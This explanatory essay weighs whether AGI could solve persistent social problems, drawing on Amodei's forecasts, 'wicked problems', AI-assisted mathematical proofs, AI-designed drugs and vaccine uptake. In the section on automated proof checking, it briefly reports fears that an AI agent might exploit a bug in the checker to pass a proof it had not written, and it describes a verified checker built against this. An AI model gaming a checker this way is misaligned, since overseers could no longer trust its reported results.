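# Could artificial general intelligence solve the social problems that humans have not solved?

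## The question and the two main answers to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a capable human. Superintelligence means one that is far better at nearly all such work than the best humans. Several companies are trying to build these systems, and some of their leaders say the systems could end most disease, lift billions of people out of poverty and make climate change much cheaper to stop. Critics answer that people already know how to do much of this. They think the problems last because people disagree about aims, will not pay, or profit from things as they are.

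In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents that pursue a user's goal on a computer for hours or days with little supervision. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Scientists use AI systems routinely; *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers 207,000 research sessions. According to Zhou's *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. Whether these systems already amount to AGI depends on how strictly one reads "nearly all".

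Supporters cite the promised cures as a reason to build more powerful systems soon, despite the risks. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei (2024), sets out these hopes in the most detail. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. His later essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same definition of the technology, and he writes that AI at this level is what raises "civilizational concerns" for him. The same systems would bring both the cures and the dangers, so getting the cures early means facing the dangers early. If a lack of intelligence is holding the cures back, more people die with each year of delay, which is a serious argument for speed. Delay does much less harm, and there is less to gain from taking the risk, if the obstacle is money or political will.

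Many Americans share the hope, at least for medicine. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in late 2025 for Anthropic's first *Public Record* survey (2026). From a list of 17 items, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, and no other item came within ten percentage points. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use the technology, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

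### The argument in three premises

The optimistic case is easier to examine as three separate premises:

1. Many social problems persist because no one has found the answer.
2. More intelligence finds more answers.
3. People use the answers once someone has found them.

Alzheimer's disease fits all three fairly well. Nobody knows how to prevent it, better research might reveal a way, and patients would want the treatment. But the argument works only if all three hold for the same problem, and we would learn little from success with Alzheimer's about problems such as a city council's failure to agree on a budget.

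Critics mostly accept that more intelligence would produce more answers. Some argue that we already know the answer, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2025) does when he writes about city water in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*. Others doubt that people will use what the machines find. Adoption is often slower than the technology industry predicts, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, and a brilliant system that nobody uses has almost no economic effect. Many critics hold both views.

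The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents a milder version of the doubt about use. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. Someone who accepts the comparison can expect enormous benefits from AI, but only as quickly as people and institutions adopt it.

Amodei writes that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, even when there is loud opposition. The technologies that stall, such as nuclear power, tend to be those that need a collective political decision. If he is right, the premise that people use good answers is much more likely to hold for a pill than for a power station or a tax law.

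People's confidence that more intelligence will find new answers depends a good deal on where they work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also think AI could by then take over at least 80% of their present job, compared with only 5% of US workers.

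Park (2026) describes the survey behind those numbers in the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees in the same month. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but differed about the future. When Morning Consult repeated the questions in September with 7,613 adults, the 39% figure rose to 44%.

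Staff at an AI company see the newest systems every day, which could make them better judges. They also chose to work there and have a stake in its success, so 91% is weak evidence about what will happen. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet. More importantly, the question was about technical ability, regardless of whether any employer would use it. Someone could answer yes to the question about a Nobel-level discovery and still think that poverty will look much the same in 2030.

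### Returns to intelligence and their limits

Amodei does not think that intelligence solves everything. He rejects the idea that machines smarter than humans would transform the world within days, but also the idea that they would add very little because data and social factors already limit the pace of progress. He uses a concept from economics to find a position in between.

In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much more a firm produces when it adds one worker or machine and changes nothing else. This return can fall to zero. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Suppose it has 50 planes and 80 pilots, and each plane takes one pilot. An 81st pilot adds nothing, because there are already enough pilots to fly all 50 planes. Planes are the limiting factor, the input whose shortage limits the result however much there is of the others.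 Amodei proposes asking the same about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster or better a task gets done with more intelligence and all else unchanged.

He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, use any tool that a person can use through a computer, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that with that much intelligence available, something else will usually be scarce, and he lists five candidates.

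One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another limit is the need for data. Accelerators supply so few measurements that particle physicists can't choose between the theories they already have, and a cleverer physicist would face the same shortage.

His third limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so huge gains in computing power extend a forecast only slightly. For example, if an error doubles every day, making the starting measurement a thousand times more precise extends the useful forecast by about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

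Humans also impose constraints, through laws, habits, the rules for clinical trials and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks many of these arrangements are wasteful or harmful but hard to change by acceptable means. Physical laws are the last constraints. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Human attention at Anthropic is a small present-day example of a limiting factor. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and according to Zhou, agents spend 80% of their time waiting for human replies. More agents would add little until people find a quicker way to check the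 work. Employees are looking for one, and now spend time building tools to monitor their agents.

That response is a small example of Amodei's boldest claim, that intelligence gets around many of these limits over time. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments. Instant thinking alone would only cut the project to four years. But some of the thinking could go into shortening the wait. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator to supply missing data, or design trials that need fewer patients. So Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though physical laws will always limit it. For him, the key question is how fast and in what order this happens, and he offers a guess for each field, such as the 5 to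 10 years for biology.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much to the limits on what intelligence can achieve. He expects even smarter successors to add less than one might imagine, because the returns to intelligence fall as other factors become the constraint. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is a fair point about laboratories, because listing the obstacles people can see today doesn't prove that nobody will get past them.

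The argument that intelligence can find ways around constraints applies poorly to constraints that come from humans. When a scientist finds a way around a slow experiment, nobody loses anything. Getting around people who object means persuading, compensating or overriding them, and Amodei says he does not think coercion is ethically acceptable. He would look for workarounds only "within ethical limits", for example by helping to improve the system of clinical trials. A more intelligent system might be very good at persuasion and at designing fair compensation, but it would still need somebody to agree.

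Amodei judges whether intelligence is scarce in a field by looking at how past discoveries were made. He argues that a tiny number of researchers made most of the big discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Successful projects were also often small and cheap, so a lack of money probably didn't hold them back. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from successes. Failed ideas might show that experiments or funding were the obstacle, but they are much harder to trace.

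He is most hopeful about biology. He is less hopeful about economic growth in poor countries, where he expects corruption and weak institutions to get in the way. He expects AI to make climate technology cheaper but grants that there are other obstacles to dealing with climate change. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently help peace and democracy, since it can serve both sides of a conflict. On politics, at least, the best-known optimist and his critics disagree less than one would expect from the slogans.

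### Problems without a correct answer

An older and more radical objection to both sides is that many social problems have no correct answer. Both talk as if there were one that somebody either knows or does not know. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973), who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called such problems "wicked". They thought the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. They argued that science had developed by working on "tame" problems, like those of mathematics or chess, where the task is clear and everyone can see when it is done.

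A wicked problem has no definitive statement. One person will say the problem of poverty is low wages, another will say it is poor schooling, and a third will say it is the way the whole economy works. Each description implies a remedy, so people who disagree about the remedy cannot settle the matter by first agreeing on the problem.

There is also no final test of a solution to a social problem. Rittel and Webber held that a policy cannot be "correct or false" the way a proof can, because a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness. A new road may shorten journeys for commuters but ruin a neighbourhood. With more data, planners could measure both effects, but the data would not determine how much of one is worth how much of the other.

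Finally, planners cannot try again without consequences, as a mathematician can after a mistake. When a city builds the wrong motorway, people have already been moved out of their homes, and the road will remain for decades.

If Rittel and Webber are right, a large class of problems has no answer for a superintelligence to discover. But their reasons don't fully support that conclusion. They allowed that one can speak of an optimal solution after imposing severe qualifications, which governments do all the time. Once a council has decided to supply every household with water at a given price, finding the cheapest network of pipes is a tame problem. Progress is also possible without a final answer. As Amodei notes, many countries have gone from poor to rich, and they did so without agreeing on what poverty is. The objection is strongest against the idea that a machine could settle what people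 should want.

Other problems persist even though everyone wants the same thing. In a collective-action problem, all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. Each party may have reasoned correctly from its own interest, so giving them all a cleverer adviser could change nothing. An agreement that changes the incentives might help if someone is able to enforce it. Intelligence could help design the agreement, but it could contribute much less to the power to enforce it.

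### What is missing?

The general argument cannot decide between the two answers, because different problems persist for different reasons. It is more useful to take them one at a time and ask what is missing. There are four main possibilities, and a single problem can involve more than one:

- **A known answer.** Nobody has worked out what to do. This is where returns to intelligence should be highest, because thinking is the scarce input.
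- **Data.** The facts that would decide between possible answers do not exist yet. Intelligence can help people to collect them sooner or to need fewer of them, but somebody still has to run the experiment or take the measurement.
- **Agreement on aims.** People want different things, or weigh the same things differently. A machine can work out what each choice would cost and look for compromises. It cannot show that one side's values are the correct ones.
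- **The willingness and power of those who must act.** The answer is known and the aim agreed, but the people who would have to pay, vote or give something up do not do it, or those who want to act lack the means. More intelligence helps here only if it makes action cheaper, changes minds or brings about a bargain that the parties will keep.

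## Open problems in mathematics: answers that humans had missed

An open problem in mathematics is usually solved once someone finds the answer. Nobody has to raise money or win a vote before a proof counts. If machines can find answers that people have missed, we should expect to see them do it first in mathematics.

As recently as 2025, AI systems had made only modest progress on open problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that experts had worked on for decades.

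### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number *x*, and the hypothesis limits the error in that estimate to roughly the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 280 trillion primes below 10<sup>16</sup>, and the error should be at most on the order of 100 million. Bernhard Riemann stated the idea in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. He proposed that, apart from some trivial cases, every point where this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, so all these points lie on one line.

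AI systems reached the proof in stages. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had, in the attempt, raised the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, OpenAI published a 199-page proof by one of its models that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had previously excluded more than a narrowing sliver of the region where zeros might lie. The new result limits the error to roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, or 100 trillion when *x* is 10<sup>16</sup>, which is still far weaker than Riemann's limit.

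On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a mathematical argument.

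Other mathematicians confirmed the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one of these checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

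Few people expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Williams also mentions a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo drafted without AI and had shown months before to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a person was about to settle the question anyway, and AI brought the answer forward by much less than Tao's date suggests.

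### Fluids and networks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The word "smooth" matters because, as Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians had sometimes used awkward, artificial forces to make fluids behave strangely. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?*

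According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies all such allegations. Tao (2026) points out in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that Alpöge and Buckmaster were themselves building on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that blowup can happen with no outside force.

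A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables joining a group of towns. Since the 1990s computer scientists have had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an equally fast method that makes no random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the result in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves.

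### How many problems, and what kind

Three famous results could be luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to measure progress more broadly by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The ranking measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty, and the count includes proofs that people found with heavy AI help. Still, a jump this large would be hard to explain by the choice of list.

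Among the top 300 problems in the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and a fast machine might find one by trying many cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If AI systems had mostly produced counterexamples, their success might owe more to brute search than to insight, as is commonly suspected.

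Leech and colleagues count a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's mass release of October 6, with 78 among 372 problems, or 21%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them. It says it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

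### Propose, check, discard, repeat

Much of this success depends on a simple loop:

1. Someone states the problem in a form that a computer can read.
2. An AI system proposes a proof, or part of one.
3. A proof checker tests every step.
4. The system discards what fails, sometimes learns from the error, and tries again.

The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises an early version of a paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues. Language models often produce nonsense that sounds confident, so the researchers had a model suggest proof strategies and used the proof checker Lean to verify each step. The system solved nine open problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

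Fast, automatic checking matters because it lets a system that almost always fails still find a proof. Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the system makes 30,000 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9999<sup>30,000</sup>, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of finding a proof. If each check takes one minute, a thousand computers can check every attempt in half an hour, and nobody has to read the failed ones.

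The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If they all share the same blind spot, 30,000 attempts may be no better than one. But real systems do better than repeating independent attempts because they can build on partial results, as Claude's route to the Riemann hypothesis suggests.

The check has to be very accurate as well. If a checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, we would expect 30,000 attempts to produce three correct proofs and about 30 wrong ones that pass. Ten out of eleven accepted proofs would be false, and running more attempts would not improve the ratio. This is why mathematicians worry about bugs in Lean itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a spike of such bugs in 2026, after AI models had become good at finding them. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent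 do this unasked, but built a checker that is mathematically proved to be correct, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

People still do much of the work of specifying the problem. Erdős sometimes phrased his questions ambiguously, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A checker can confirm that a proof matches a formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether the statement captures what people wanted to know. That judgment is usually a minor task in mathematics, but it may be the main point of dispute for a problem like poverty.

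### From theorems to pension reform

If a government used the same loop to reform its schools or pensions, an AI system could write 30,000 proposals in an afternoon. But to test any of them, the government would have to put it into practice and wait. A child who starts school under a new curriculum leaves more than a decade later, and a pension rule may take 40 years to show its full effects. Clinical trials are also slow, but researchers can repeat them with new patients, while a country cannot school the same children again.

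If each of the world's roughly 200 countries tried a different reform every ten years, testing 30,000 reforms would take 1,500 years. With the same odds of one in 10,000, the first decade would have a 2% chance of producing a success. Even then, people might not agree that the reform had succeeded, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

AI's success in mathematics supports the premise that more intelligence leads to more answers, since the results were new and experts had failed to find them for decades. One hint about how the systems did it comes from Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), in which the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". If AI systems are good at applying known methods in fields where nobody had thought of using them, they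 might do the same with policies, for example by finding one city's fix for truancy in a report that no official elsewhere has read.

This is a reason to expect better proposals, though how much better is uncertain. Williams suggests that the skill behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that such systems could still struggle to plan a wedding. A larger difficulty is that mathematicians agreed on the aim before anyone began, while a pension reform has to divide money between workers and retired people. If Rittel and Webber are right, no test can show that any one division is correct.

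A proof also doesn't need anyone's consent to be valid. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that after the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI with the words "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". The group's objection could not invalidate any of the proofs, whereas pensioners who object to a reform can vote out the government that proposed it.

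They would also want reasons. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. It also quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł's complaint that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all. Mathematicians can accept the theorem anyway because they trust the checkers. A minister proposing an equally unreadable pension plan would have no checker to cite.

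Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that many social problems contain technical subproblems, like the council's search for the cheapest water pipes, which share with mathematics an agreed aim and answers that can be checked quickly. Once a country has settled its pension rules and its assumptions about wages and lifespans, for example, a computer can work out which contribution rate keeps the fund solvent. AI should be extremely good at such tasks. Solving them can also make the political part easier, since a cheaper plan leaves more money to compensate those who lose.

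*Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), by Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, describes how routing software much simpler than today's AI systems let Boston run 50 fewer school buses and save $5 million a year. The researchers also used the software to work out new school start times, so that teenagers could sleep later and buses could serve several schools in turn. Many younger children would have had to start much earlier. Parents protested, and the district dropped the new timetable within weeks, although it kept the bus routes. Better software could have offered more timetables, but parents and officials would still have had to agree on whose needs to put first.

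## Disease: finding treatments and getting them to people

Almost everyone agrees that fewer people should be ill. But a computer can't quickly check whether a medicine works, and a medicine that works still has to reach the people who need it.

A new treatment has to go through discovery, testing and delivery. In discovery, scientists find a target in the body and a substance that acts on it. In testing, doctors give the substance to people to learn whether it is safe and works. In delivery, somebody pays for the treatment and gets it to patients who are willing to take it. More intelligence should help most with discovery, so its effect on disease depends largely on how much testing and delivery limit progress.

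### Could biologists make discoveries ten times faster?

Amodei describes 50 to 100 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty summarises the hoped-for results as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and ending most cancers.

Amodei bases the forecast on a small class of discoveries, mostly tools that let biologists measure living things or alter them precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that researchers make about one such discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He argues that with many more talented researchers, they could come at least ten times as often.

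Amodei's three reasons are that few people made these discoveries, that many could have come earlier, and that the budgets were often small. These reasons are good but not conclusive. CRISPR took so long partly because biologists lacked data. They knew of strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, but they had to sequence enough genomes to compare before they recognised, in 2005, that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. Other discoveries were late because colleagues didn't believe in them. Amodei gives the example of the technology behind mRNA vaccines, whose inventor struggled for years to win support. More intelligence would have produced more such ideas, but someone would still have had to fund them.

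Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs experiments as well as analysing data, using laboratory robots or telling people what to do. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so thousands of these biologists could work on different ones at once. He limits the speedup to a factor of ten because experiments take time and some have to be done in sequence. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because too many things would have to go right the first time. Some readers think even this is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one of them objects that he seems to assume AI systems only a bit smarter than the smartest humans, without giving a reason why progress would stop there.

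His proof of principle is AlphaFold, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2020. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

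Biologists now routinely look up protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, and a later version also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over half a century, and few other questions in biology come with so much clean data. Biologists also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking that protein will make a patient better.

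### The first drugs designed with AI

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three of the candidates have reached the last stage of human trials or gone beyond it:

| Drug | Condition | Trials so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis, a skin disease | In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
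| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | In 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo | Main results of a trial with about 320 patients, expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two trials, each planned for 786 patients, are under way | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval and has the best evidence. *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that the application is based on results from nearly 3,000 patients and that the FDA should decide by mid-March. *EADV 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for an older drug that works in the same way.

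AI's contribution to this is less clear. The company Nimbus found zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulation and machine learning, and scientists already knew the protein it blocks. AIAIAI.FYI notes that even Nimbus's head of research declines to call it the first AI-approved drug, because the company identified the compound in 2020.

AI did much more of the work on rentosertib. Generative AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. According to a lead investigator, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If the drug works, it will be an example of AI finding an answer that people had missed. The early result is encouraging, but only about 18 patients took the top dose, and lung measurements vary a lot from day to day. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, announced in September that the first patient in a larger trial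 had received a dose. Patients at 47 centres in China will take either the drug or a placebo for a year.

A trial of another drug for the same lung disease suggests why doctors want the larger study. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bristol Myers Squibb tested admilparant, which nobody presents as an AI drug, on about 1,255 adults for 52 weeks. Patients who took 60 mg twice a day did significantly better than those on placebo. The 120 mg dose also slowed the decline, but the difference from placebo was not statistically significant. One would expect the larger dose to work at least as well, and the company could find out only by testing both.

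Some AI-designed drugs have failed too. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial. She writes that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, the first round of human trials, but that this advantage may not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so success there is little evidence that AI picks the right targets.

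### Why faster discovery shortens the wait so little

Suppose a treatment takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the 4 years shrink to about two weeks. But testing still takes 8 years, so patients wait about 8 years instead of 12. Making discovery a million times faster would save only about another two weeks. The part of a process that you don't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, which engineers know as Amdahl's law.

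Zasocitinib fits the pattern fairly well. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so about seven years will have passed by the time the FDA decides whether to approve it, however quickly the software worked.

Doctors can test many drugs at once, so a long wait for each drug doesn't have to mean few drugs. If researchers start ten times as many trials this year, then in eight years they should have roughly ten times as many new treatments. Amodei relies on this when he writes of "massive parallelization". It is a strong reason to think that fast discovery is useful even when trials are slow. But with eight-year trials, only treatments that AI discovered in the first two years would reach patients within ten, so his forecast also needs shorter trials.

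Parallel testing also needs money and patients, and once ideas for drugs are plentiful, the number of volunteers becomes the limiting factor. According to FDA figures reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1. About 33% of those pass phase 2, a first look at whether the drug works, and 25% to 30% of the rest pass phase 3, the large final trials. So of 1,000 drugs that enter human trials, about 230 reach phase 3 and about 60 or 70 pass. If each phase 3 trial takes 1,000 patients, those 230 trials need 230,000 volunteers, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients.

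Better candidates would ease the shortage because fewer of them would fail. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 66%, 120 to 140 of the 1,000 drugs would succeed. Raising the phase 1 rate from 70% to 90% would give only 75 to 90 successes. The good phase 1 record of AI drugs therefore matters less than the results due in 2028 and 2029. Even then, AI would have to succeed with many drugs before anyone could tell skill from luck.

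Better drugs could also make trials shorter. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and doctors need huge studies to detect such a small benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A statistical rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> patients to have a good chance of detecting an effect, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the normal spread between patients. If the effect is a tenth of the spread, each group needs about 1,600 patients, but if the drug works five times as well, each group needs about 64.

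Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects future treatments to need about a year from start to finish.

COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case, though. The virus was spreading so fast that researchers only had to wait a few months for enough unvaccinated volunteers to fall ill, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew the results. Testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take much longer, however good the drug was, because healthy volunteers might not develop symptoms for ten years. To go faster, researchers would need an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts who will become ill. AI might well find one, but researchers would have to follow patients for years before they could trust it.

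So Amodei's forecast seems most plausible for diseases that progress quickly and drugs that work very well. For slow diseases, researchers might have many promising drug candidates but few proven cures ten years after powerful AI arrives.

### Measles, which has had a vaccine since 1963

Some diseases persist long after researchers have found and tested a way to prevent or treat them. Doctors have used the measles vaccine for more than 60 years, and two doses protect about 97% of recipients. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that about 11 million people caught measles in 2024 and about 95,000 died of it, most of them young children. That year, 84% of the world's children received a first dose and 76% received a second.

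Even these rates can be too low to stop measles, which is one of the most contagious diseases known. In a population without immunity, one infected person passes it on to about 15 others. An outbreak shrinks only when each case causes fewer than one new case, so more than 14 of every 15 people, or about 93%, have to be immune. Because the vaccine doesn't work for everyone, about 96% of people need to have had it. A country can miss that target if one family in twenty goes unvaccinated.

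Most of the children who die of measles live in poor or war-torn places, where the family may be willing to have them vaccinated but no nurse comes to do it. A shortage of money is part of the reason. Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, asked donors for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. By the end of its fundraising summit in June 2025, it had pledges of a little over $9 billion, and the United States had announced that it would stop contributing.

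In rich countries the measles vaccine is easy to get, but some parents refuse it. In the 2024–25 school year, 92.5% of American kindergartners had received the vaccine, and 3.6% had an exemption from at least one required vaccine. In 2025, an outbreak began in a part of West Texas where many families decline vaccines. It led to 762 confirmed cases, and two unvaccinated children died.

Amodei writes that developing a cure is different from eradicating a disease, and he worries about an "opt out" problem in which people turn down treatments that would help them. He expects the problem to fade with time, since people generally do use medicines once they exist. But it can also grow. American measles vaccination rates were lower after the pandemic than before it, although the vaccine had not changed.

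A more intelligent system might not be able to persuade the parents. *The hard problems for superintelligence*, a short essay, argues that AI is better at identifying diseases than at getting people to take their medicine, because information alone seldom changes habits or values. The essay allows that a machine with superhuman powers of persuasion might succeed, but in ways that "could be deeply unsafe". A patient AI adviser that answers a worried parent's questions at any hour could do some good. It would probably help less with parents who refuse because they distrust the authorities, since they may distrust the machine for the same reason.

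### What the aid cuts may cost in lives

Governments can also take away treatment that people already receive. In early 2025 the US government began to dismantle its aid agency, USAID, and said it had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. Several European governments also reduced their aid.

The best-known estimate, published by Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2025, is that the US cuts could cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five.

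The researchers first compared 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, some of which had received a lot of USAID money per person and some little or none. After adjusting for differences such as income and health spending, they found that high funding was associated with 15% fewer deaths overall and 32% fewer among young children. They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding as before and once with the cuts, and calculated the difference in deaths.

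The result is a projection, not a count of people who have died, and the researchers' range is about 8 to 20 million. The first step is the weaker one because USAID may have spent more in countries whose governments were already improving their health services, in which case the comparison attributes some of their work to the agency. The total will be lower if other donors or the countries themselves replace part of the money.

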